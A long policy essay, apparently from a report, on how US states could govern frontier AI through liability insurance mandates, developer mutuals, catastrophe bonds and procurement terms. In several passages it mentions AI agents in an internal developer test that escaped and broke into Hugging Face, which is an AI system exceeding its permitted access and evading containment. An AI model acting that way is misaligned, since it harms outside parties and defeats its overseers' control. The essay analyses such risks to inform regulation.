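IVOs also have an advantage that Weil does not discuss. An insurer has no financial reason to prevent harm that courts will not make the developer pay for, such as most of the lost income from an outage, but a state could tell an IVO to consider that harm. A state could also combine the two systems by licensing IVOs and having the insurer, rather than the developer, choose one. That would remove the conflict of interest, if an insurer was willing to sell the cover.

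Trout's mutual also has a conflict of interest, because the developers under inspection would own the inspector. He replies that no single policyholder would control the board, and that members would have a reason to police one another because they would share the cost of claims. Mutuals have a good record of preventing losses, and even people who doubt that insurers make good regulators accept that specialists can reduce harm. But a frontier mutual might have only five or six members, each with secrets to keep from the others. If two of the largest threatened to leave, the mutual would risk losing much of its income.

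Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to set premiums crudely, as cyber insurers did. Trout answers that a government agency would also struggle with the technology, because nearly all the expertise is inside AI companies. But a regulator can require a test without knowing how much it reduces the chance of a disaster, whereas an insurer needs some estimate to justify a discount. Trout acknowledges that relying on insurers could leave government without its own expertise, but replies that insurers can also support public rules, as when they lobbied for airbags.

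Massachusetts is considering more direct regulation. In July 2026, its Senate voted to require independent reviews of catastrophic risk at least every 120 days, with public results. The state could not use the findings to stop development, and as of August the House and governor had not agreed to the plan. Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, reports that Anthropic supports the plan. OpenAI warns that the reviews would delay models that could help defend against cyberattacks. It prefers Illinois's annual audit, which mainly checks whether developers follow their own safety plans.

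### Writing the mandate

A state would first have to decide which companies must carry insurance. Illinois puts its heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. That threshold would include the companies most able to pay for insurance but miss a start-up that had trained a powerful model with investors' money. A threshold based on training compute could include the start-up. But Ball notes that such thresholds go out of date quickly, and several missed the first reasoning models, which gained much of their ability after the main training run. He would regulate companies rather than models. A state could combine the approaches by requiring insurance from any company that passes a regularly updated compute threshold, and basing the amount on the size of the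 company's operations.

The required amount affects both safety and whether anyone will sell the policy. Insurers told Trout that a few of them might offer up to a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit. A $300 million policy would then cost $18 million to $30 million a year. He expects the market to fail if the required cover is much above $500 million, so his proposed $2 billion mandate would need a new insurer.

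In the earlier example, a developer with $2 billion needed $4 billion at stake before monitoring was worth its cost, so $2 billion of insurance would fill the gap. The same cover would add only 1.5% to the $131 billion that Anthropic already has. Inability to pay for ordinary accidents is therefore a weak reason to make the richest developers carry insurance. Trout gives a better reason, which is that developers are racing one another and may underestimate rare dangers, so an outsider with money at risk could act as a check.

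A large deductible would keep a rich developer careful about smaller accidents. If the developer paid the first $1 billion of any loss, it would have as much reason to avoid a $500 million accident as it would without insurance.

Weil and Trout disagree about which harms the policy should cover. Weil wants it to cover every harm private insurers can afford to insure. He argues that the same precautions, such as security, containment and monitoring, prevent both ordinary losses and catastrophes. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face supports his argument, since a more dangerous model could escape through the same weaknesses. The argument is weaker for everyday failures, such as a chatbot's bad advice, which share few causes with a catastrophe.

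Trout would make developers insure only against catastrophes, and bar insurers from excluding biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure. He expects a broad mandate with coverage limits of about $100 million to produce many small policies and little investigation. An industry insider told him that catastrophic risk might become one more task on somebody's "already crowded desk". A state could avoid part of this problem by requiring separate limits for catastrophes, so that claims over chatbots could not use up the coverage for a disaster.

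The state also has to decide which insurers qualify. Weak insurers might sell cheap policies and then be unable to pay claims, so Trout would accept only those with a high financial strength rating, such as an A from AM Best. He would exclude captives that insure only their parent company. Google could use a captive to meet the requirement with its own money and no independent check, while smaller rivals would have to buy cover on the open market. Weil's argument also weighs against captives, because it depends on someone other than the developer having money at risk. As a compromise, the state could count only the share of a captive's risk that is passed to outside reinsurers.

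Finally, the insurer needs to know when to reassess the developer. Weil would have it insure the developer's whole business one year at a time and adjust the premium as the business changes, much as workers' compensation insurers estimate an employer's payroll and correct the bill at the end of the year. Routine model updates would not need a new policy. Only larger changes, including the discovery of capabilities beyond those already tested, would trigger a new assessment. The law should also require one for new internal uses, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during a test. It would need to specify whether a developer could keep working during the assessment, because otherwise a slow insurer could delay a release as effectively as a regulator.

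### If no insurer will sell

Under a strict mandate, a developer without insurance would have to stop development. Weil accepts this if the premium reflects the danger, and says that forcing a company to slow down or change course would be "the system working". But an insurer might refuse because it doesn't understand the risk, or because one customer's claims could bankrupt it. The refusal would then be weak evidence that the developer was dangerous. Trout calls halting AI development because insurance is unavailable a "pyrrhic victory".

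He would encourage developers to form a mutual insurer first. Engineers from member companies could work for the insurer temporarily, as happens in the nuclear industry. Developers could probably form the mutual without a new state law, because a federal statute from 1986 lets companies in the same line of business create a jointly owned liability insurer that is licensed in one state and operates nationwide. McCarran-Ferguson would protect much of the mutual's work from federal antitrust law, but the mutual could not organize a boycott against a rival.

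If developers refused to join a mutual, a state could create a joint underwriting association, a pool that insurers must join to do business there. Many states set up such pools in the 1970s, when doctors could not find malpractice insurance. Trout expects a pool to charge more than a mutual and invest less in safety, so the threat of a pool might persuade developers to cooperate. Insurers might respond by leaving the state, as home insurers threatened to do in California after the Northridge earthquake. The state could encourage them to stay by limiting each insurer's share of a loss, but this would also reduce the cover.

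### How nuclear plants insure against disaster

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 is the main American precedent for insuring against a disaster that one company could not pay for. Utilities did not want to build nuclear plants without insurance, and insurers would not offer enough. Congress required operators to buy the $60 million of coverage that private insurers could sell at the time, and promised up to $500 million of federal money beyond that. Congress later replaced most of the federal money with payments from the industry.

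The system now has several layers:

- **Private insurance:** Each large nuclear plant site must carry $500 million of liability cover.
- **Shared payments:** If damages exceed that amount, every operator owes up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, wherever the accident happened. It pays no more than about $25 million per reactor in any year. With about 95 reactors, this layer provides nearly $16 billion.
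- **Congress:** The law generally limits the industry's liability to the first two layers, which total about $16.3 billion. Congress has promised to consider what further help victims need, but it has not set aside money for this.

A 2024 law extended the system to the end of 2065. Operators have never had to make the shared payments. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, well within the first layer.

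The private layer comes from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool that has no competitors for this coverage. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adds a surcharge for those it judges riskier. Trout reports that its ratings correlate with the federal regulator's findings and with a private safety index that plant operators compile. This is good evidence that its inspectors can recognize riskier plants, though they may rely partly on the same information as the regulator.

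Trout also cites a 1981 study which found that nuclear insurance premiums implied about one serious accident in every 400 years of running a reactor, while the government estimated one in every 20,000. A 1992 review of actual incidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. Premiums also have to cover expenses and compensate insurers for uncertainty, so the insurers may have expected fewer accidents than their prices implied. But an insurer that added a large margin would still have set better prices than one that trusted the official estimate.

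None of this shows how much insurers made nuclear plants safer. Serious incidents have become much rarer, but insurers' effect is hard to isolate because federal inspectors also work full time at every plant and operators created their own inspection body after Three Mile Island. The industry's mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, covers members' own property damage and lost output, not injuries to the public. Its record is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for an AI mutual that would mostly cover harm to the public.

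Weil would copy the second layer by making frontier developers share the cost of any catastrophe that one of them could not pay for. If five developers each owed up to $20 billion, they could provide $100 billion, or 10% of the damage in a $1 trillion disaster. They would also have a reason to watch one another. Nuclear operators could cooperate easily because most were utilities with local monopolies, but OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers. Each would hesitate to open its systems to the other, and might use safety complaints to slow a rival. Rich companies would also pay the largest share, even if they were careful.

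### Federal terrorism reinsurance

Before September 11, 2001, insurers usually covered terrorism without charging extra. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and many then excluded terrorism or raised prices sharply. Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid more than 275 times as much per dollar of coverage. Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002 and most recently extended it in 2019, through 2027.

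Under the federal terrorism insurance program, commercial insurers must offer terrorism cover, which customers can decline. If insured losses in a year exceed $200 million, the federal government pays 80% of each insurer's losses above a deductible equal to 20% of its relevant premiums. The program stops paying when total losses reach $100 billion. The Treasury can later recover money through surcharges on insurance policies. The program has never made a payment.

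Weil suggests a similar backstop for AI, with a cap large enough for the risk. Insurers could be more willing to sell larger policies if the federal government limited their losses. But the terrorism program charges insurers nothing in advance. Building owners have little influence over whether terrorists attack, whereas a developer can make its models more or less dangerous. Free reinsurance would therefore subsidize careless developers unless the government charged them for their risk, which would again be hard to measure.

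The backstop might also make insurers think harder about disasters. Trout notes that life insurers had planned for epidemics and managed fairly well during COVID-19, while insurers that covered lost business income had not foreseen long lockdowns and suffered heavy losses. He would require AI insurers to study possible disasters regularly, so that they could at least charge for the ones they had thought of. This wouldn't protect them from a failure that nobody had imagined.

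### Catastrophe bonds

Investors can take on a rare risk that insurers find too concentrated. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes that developers sell catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate fund, and the developer pays them a high yearly return. If a defined disaster happens, the fund pays for damage and the investors lose some or all of their money. Because the money is already in the fund, it could pay out even if the developer went out of business.

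Reti and Weil assume that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year. Because the risk is unfamiliar, investors might demand a yearly payment of 10% to 14%, which is the 2% plus four to six times that amount. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million could support a fund of about $350 million to $500 million. Reti and Weil think the market could later grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion.

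The contract has to define what counts as a disaster. The fund could wait for a court judgment before paying, which would be accurate but slow. It could instead pay after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to resources without permission. That would be faster, but the event might not match the harm. The fund could also pay when AI losses across the industry passed a certain total. This would avoid arguments about which developer was responsible, but weaken each developer's incentive to be careful.

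Reti and Weil would make riskier developers pay more for cover, based on an independent index of safety practices. The proposed market is too small for this to matter much to the largest companies. A developer with $100 million of cover would save $4 million a year if its rate fell from 14% to 10%. If developers paid for their own ratings, the index could also have the same conflict of interest that Weil sees in IVOs. Investors would have a reason to demand honest ratings, but they had the same reason before 2008, and many still trusted the credit-rating agencies.

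### What a state could build without Congress

| Tool | Could a state do it alone? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance mandate | Yes, for developers that do business there | Congress could override it, especially if the state dictated safety checks |
| Licensed IVOs | Yes | The state can offer protection only from claims under its own law |
| Developers' mutual | The state can encourage one | Developers have to agree to join |
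| Compulsory insurance pool | Yes | Insurers might leave |
| Catastrophe bonds | Yes, by accepting them as proof of cover | The likely amounts are small |
| Shared liability among developers | Partly | The state might be unable to collect from developers that do no business there |
| Public reinsurance | On a limited scale | A state cannot borrow as the federal government can |
| National backstop or limit on liability | No | Congress would have to pass it |

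States already use several of these tools. When an insurer fails, state guaranty funds charge the surviving insurers to help pay its customers' claims. Florida's hurricane fund reinsures home insurers for up to $17 billion a year and can raise money afterward through charges on other policies. A similar fund for AI could help with a $10 billion accident, but a $1 trillion disaster would overwhelm it.

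### If a developer leaves, or pays and changes nothing

A developer could escape a mandate that applied only to companies based in the state by moving its headquarters. A mandate on every frontier developer that sells in the state would be harder to avoid. Anthropic's latest quarterly revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. If 5% of that came from California, leaving the state's market would cost the company more than $3 billion a year, while a $2 billion policy with a premium of 10% of coverage would cost $200 million.

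A small state would have less power. A developer that earned only 0.1% of its revenue there, or $67 million, might leave to avoid the $200 million premium. But once the company had bought the policy for California, it could satisfy an identical rule elsewhere at little extra cost. Small states would therefore do better to copy a large state's terms than to write their own. Matching terms would also address part of OpenAI's objection to conflicting state rules.

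If a developer left the state to avoid the mandate, an escaped AI agent could still attack residents' computers. Leaving might also make the developer harder to sue, because courts have less power over a company that has deliberately stopped doing business in their state. Foreign developers that publish their models for anyone to download could ignore the mandate if they had no assets or customers in the United States.

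The more likely problem is that a company pays the premium and changes nothing. The $200 million premium would be about 0.3% of Anthropic's yearly revenue. A premium based only on size would not reward extra safety tests. At this price, it would probably also do little to slow expansion, which is the benefit Trout expects from crude pricing.

The insurer's power to cancel coverage would matter more than the premium it charged. A developer can do without insurance today, but under a mandate it would have to satisfy an insurer to stay in business. The insurer might still hesitate to lose a customer paying $200 million a year, particularly if that customer was also one of its owners. The state could require the insurer to report what changes it had asked for and whether the developer had made them. Regulators could then tell whether the mandate was changing the developer's behavior, even if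 they could not judge every technical demand themselves.

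## Can state purchasing change how AI models are built?

A state can set safety conditions for the AI it buys without passing a law that covers the whole industry. Before choosing a winner, it can ask bidders for test results, a safety plan or a record of past incidents. The contract can require the company to report new incidents, let the state audit its records and cover the state's losses if the product leads to legal claims (an indemnity). It can also require proof of insurance, but unlike a general insurance mandate, this applies only to companies that sign. OpenAI normally caps what it owes a customer, so an uncapped indemnity would be a significant concession.

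### What California requires

California has some of the most detailed rules. In September 2023, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to write guidelines for buying and using generative AI. The State of California (2024) published them the next March, telling agencies to assess the risks of each purchase, consult the state's technology department and have every bidder fill in a disclosure form.

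California's current rules date from February 2025. The Department of General Services' *GenAI Procurement Policy & Procedures* (2025) requires bidders to tell the state in writing if they will supply generative AI, or use it for work that materially affects a state system, the state's risk or performance of the contract. This includes "GenAI from third parties", and the state can disqualify a bidder that does not report it.

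Stricter terms apply only if the state's assessment finds moderate or high risk. The California Department of Technology's *State Model Generative AI (GenAI) Special Provisions* (2025) requires the contractor to "track and disclose the quality of the GenAI Training Data", including its accuracy and bias, and to do the same for the system's output. The state can audit both and see security logs at no cost. These terms do not require the contractor to test whether the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon.

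### Developer or reseller?

The rules define the contractor as whoever signs a contract with the state. If OpenAI sells directly to an agency, it has to meet these terms itself. If the agency buys from a small software company that uses OpenAI's model, the small company has to meet them, though it has probably never seen the training data. It could try to pass the duties on to OpenAI by contract, but OpenAI could refuse. The small company would then have to withdraw, ask the state to relax the terms or promise something it cannot deliver.

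California also collects less information in advance than it once did. The California Department of General Services' *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Reporting and Factsheet* (2024) was a form on which bidders described any generative AI they or their subcontractors planned to use. The state dropped the form in 2025 and now relies on bidders to notify it, according to the department's *2025 Summary of GenAI Changes* (2025).

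State agencies do not always know which automated systems they use. Johnson (2026) reports in *California admits using high-risk AI* that state officials found six high-risk systems in state government in 2026, a year after reporting none. Without a record of a system, officials cannot check whether its vendor is meeting the state's safety terms.

Some other states have focused on how they use AI themselves rather than on what their vendors do. Under a 2023 law, Connecticut lists the AI systems its agencies use and checks them for unlawful discrimination. A New York law signed in December 2024 requires human oversight when agencies use automated systems for decisions such as who receives benefits. Developers may have to answer more questions as a result, but neither law requires them to change their models.

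### The 2026 order

Newsom went further on March 30, 2026, with the State of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026). He gave two departments 120 days to recommend certifications in which vendors would "attest to and explain their policies and safeguards". The listed subjects are harmful bias, violations of civil rights and liberties, and illegal content such as child sexual abuse material. Officials could add other subjects, but the order does not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over a model.

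Under Newsom's Executive Order N-5-26, the certifications "may be incorporated" into contracts, so agencies do not have to use them. Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026) calls the order "legally modest in its ambition". The order does not direct agencies to reopen existing contracts, according to Akin's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026). A company could also sign an accurate description of weak safeguards, since it can explain its policy without meeting a standard.

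California could strengthen the certifications by asking for outside evidence. Laws that Newsom signed in September 2026 create a framework for IVOs and a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). An agency could require a report from an IVO or registered auditor before buying a high-risk system. It would then need someone who can understand the results, but not its own experts to repeat the tests.

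### Contracts that many governments share

A city has much less bargaining power than California. When San José asked AI companies about privacy and data use, they hesitated to answer. The city found that other governments had the same problem and organized a meeting of about 50 agencies in November 2023, according to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*. The group, now called the GovAI Coalition, had more than 150 member agencies when it published its first templates in March 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024).

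The templates include standard contract clauses and a vendor form, the GovAI Coalition's *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*. The form covers a system's purpose, intended uses and training data, and the coalition may publish the answers. The vendor again supplies the information, though it may know little about the underlying model and has a reason to make its product look good.

Governments can also share a contract through a cooperative purchase, in which one state negotiates terms that other states and cities can adopt without running their own competition. Both good and bad safety terms could spread quickly this way. The Federation of American Scientists warns that these deals can lock many governments into the same terms, and that many agencies are poorly equipped to evaluate AI.

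### When a buyer becomes a regulator

A state has more legal freedom when it spends its own money than when it regulates private business. Under the market-participant rule, courts treat a state that buys or sells much like a private company, so limits on state regulation may not apply. In *Reeves v. Stake* (1980), the Supreme Court used the rule to let South Dakota sell cement from its state-owned plant to its own residents first during a shortage. Courts later applied similar reasoning to claims that federal law preempts a state's actions.

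In *Building & Construction Trades Council v. Associated Builders* (1993), known as the Boston Harbor case, a Massachusetts agency cleaning up the harbor required contractors to accept a labor agreement that included a promise not to strike. The Supreme Court unanimously held that federal labor law did not preempt the requirement, because the agency was trying to finish its own project efficiently, as a private owner might.

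Wisconsin refused to buy from any company that had broken federal labor law three times within five years. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down the policy because it punished companies for conduct unrelated to the state's purchases. Federal law already set the penalties, and Wisconsin could not add its own by withholding contracts.

A requirement to test the chatbot that will answer residents' questions about benefits is close to *Boston Harbor*, because the state wants its own service to work. A requirement to report the same model's failures elsewhere is also close, because those failures could reveal a flaw in what the state is using. A rule that the state will buy only from developers that publish safety plans for every model they train is closer to *Gould*. The state could argue that a careless company is an unreliable supplier,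 but that argument gets weaker the more the condition concerns products the state does not buy.

In 2007, the federal appeals court that covers California let a Southern California air quality agency require state and local governments to buy cleaner vehicles, although federal law generally stops local governments from setting emission standards for new vehicles. By the same logic, a state should be able to require technical safeguards in the AI models it buys.

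Newsom's order may come closer to the limit because it asks officials for ways to keep the state from contracting with companies that courts have found unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties, a restriction that resembles Wisconsin's rule. However, *Gould* relied on the unusually broad preemptive effect of federal labor law, and many civil rights laws allow state remedies. Preemption is an issue only when a federal law conflicts with the state's condition, and both the FRONTIER Act and the White House's planned legislation would let states set rules for their own AI purchases.

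### How much is a state's business worth?

Bloomberg Government's *California AI Order's Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up* argues that vendors cannot afford to give up California's market. This may be true of companies that mainly sell software to governments, but it seems overstated for frontier developers.

There is no good public total for what states spend on frontier models, but subscription prices allow a rough estimate. If California bought a $30 monthly subscription for each of its roughly 250,000 state employees, it would spend $90 million a year, or 0.13% of Anthropic's annual revenue of about $67 billion. Subscriptions for all of the roughly 5.5 million people who work for state governments would cost about $2 billion a year, or 3% of Anthropic's revenue, and several developers would probably share that money. Agencies that used AI agents heavily could spend much more.

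A developer would risk far more by refusing to comply with an insurance mandate than with a purchasing rule, because it could lose its private customers in the state as well as the government's business.

A small contract can still justify an inexpensive precaution. If 40% of California's $90 million were profit, the developer would earn $36 million, more than the $20 million cost of monitoring in the earlier example. A state with 25,000 employees would generate only $3.6 million in profit on the same terms. That state might get a test report the developer had already written, but it could not expect the developer to delay a release or train a model differently.

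The Government Contractor (2026) predicts that California's terms will influence companies' AI policies nationally or even globally. That is more likely if other states copy the terms, because a developer could then spread the cost of complying over many contracts.

### The government's cars

Federal car purchases offer an encouraging precedent. In 1964, Congress told the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies, to set safety standards for the government's passenger cars. The GSA published 17 standards in June 1965, covering features such as padded dashboards, dual braking systems and steering columns that absorb the force of a crash. The government bought tens of thousands of cars a year in a market of about nine million.

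Carmakers added many of the features to the cars they sold to the public. General Motors, Chrysler and American Motors fitted energy-absorbing steering columns to most of their 1967 models. Federal researchers later estimated that these columns reduced drivers' risk of death in frontal crashes by about 12%.

Besides the purchasing rules, carmakers were under pressure because they could see regulation coming. Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed* in November 1965, senators were holding hearings on car safety, and Congress passed a general safety law in September 1966. But Congress told the new regulators to base their first standards on existing ones, and the regulators drew heavily on the GSA's list. Even a small buyer can therefore influence safety by working out requirements that legislators later apply to everyone.

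Carmakers also had a reason to use one design for all their customers, since separate versions complicate production. AI developers likewise have reason not to train a separate model for each buyer, but they can cheaply add a filter or usage limit for a single customer. A state that asks for safer training might therefore improve the model for everyone, while one that asks for safer answers might improve only the version it buys.

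### Security certificates for cloud services

Cloud companies have often built separate versions of their services for government. Since 2011, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) has set common security requirements for cloud services that hold federal data. An accredited assessor, usually paid by the vendor, checks the service. Amazon and Microsoft, for example, sell separate government clouds, so some of the extra protection does not reach their other customers.

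The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found that the program's authorizations rose from 390 to 926 between June 2017 and July 2019. But 15 of the 24 agencies it surveyed said they did not always use the program. In 2024, GAO reported that companies estimated authorization cost between $300,000 and $3.7 million. A frontier developer could easily pay that, but a start-up might not bid. These figures don't measure whether certified services suffer fewer breaches.

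Certification does not rule out security failures. In 2023, hackers linked to China used Microsoft's cloud to get into the email of senior American officials, including the commerce secretary. A federal review board called Microsoft's security culture inadequate, although the company had held authorizations under FedRAMP, the federal security program for cloud services, for years. The State Department discovered the attack because it had paid for detailed activity logs. Microsoft then gave more customers access to such logs at no extra charge, so the department's records ended up improving security for others. California's right to see an AI contractor's security logs could be useful in the same way if agencies employ people who read them.

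States have already copied the federal system for certifying cloud services. Texas requires its agencies to use certified services and accepts a federal certificate as proof. A similar arrangement for AI would let a developer satisfy several states with one set of tests.

### Buyers who want fewer limits

In 2026, the Pentagon used its buying power to press Anthropic to remove restrictions on the use of its AI model, Claude. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still barred them from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic refused. Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk on March 3, and the Pentagon ordered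 it removed from military systems within 180 days.

Hegseth used two laws, and the courts have split over them. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. She wrote that national security "is not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order that military contractors stop doing business with it.

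In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority accepted that restricted models might shut down unexpectedly during military operations. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court probably will.

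Anthropic kept both restrictions even though it says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. A state that threatened to withhold a $90 million contract would be unlikely to change something a rich developer cared about as much. States will have more influence over precautions that developers already accept in principle but have not made a priority.

Anthropic's lawyer argued that a government that distrusted Claude could simply not buy it, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). States can likewise reject an unsafe product, but the Supreme Court held in 1996 that the First Amendment generally stops governments from ending a contract to punish the contractor's speech. A state that blacklisted OpenAI for supporting a liability shield, for example, would risk a lawsuit.

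Newsom's order also responds to federal blacklists. If the state's chief information security officer finds a new federal supply chain designation improper, state agencies will receive guidance on how to keep buying from the designated company. The Pentagon's action against Anthropic came nearly four weeks before the order, so it may not count as "new", though the officer can also review other federal purchasing changes.

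Federal civilian agencies have their own terms for AI. A GSA clause that became mandatory for new contracts on October 19, 2026, requires contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to prioritize accuracy and objectivity, and lets the government evaluate models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, considers that phrase dangerously vague, according to Will (2026), in *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*.

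Cleary Gottlieb's *California Issues Executive Order on Procurement* (2026) warns that steps a company takes against bias to satisfy California might look like ideological bias to federal officials. A developer could configure a separate version for each government, but then neither would have much influence over the underlying model.

### Models that no state buys

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were part of an internal OpenAI test, and no state had bought them. A state that buys ChatGPT could demand that OpenAI also contain its internal tests, but OpenAI would weigh the cost and intrusion against a contract that brings in a small part of its revenue. If Congress later regulated such tests, OpenAI could cite *Gould* to argue that the state was trying to control conduct unrelated to its purchase.

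People harmed by a private company's use of the same model usually cannot enforce the state's contract, since they did not sign it. The state can enforce it, but an agency that relies on a system to process benefits may hesitate to cancel the contract and leave people waiting for their money.

An agency can also download an open model for free and run it on its own servers. If it buys nothing from the developer, the state has no contract through which to demand safety tests or incident reports, and the agency has to do the testing itself.
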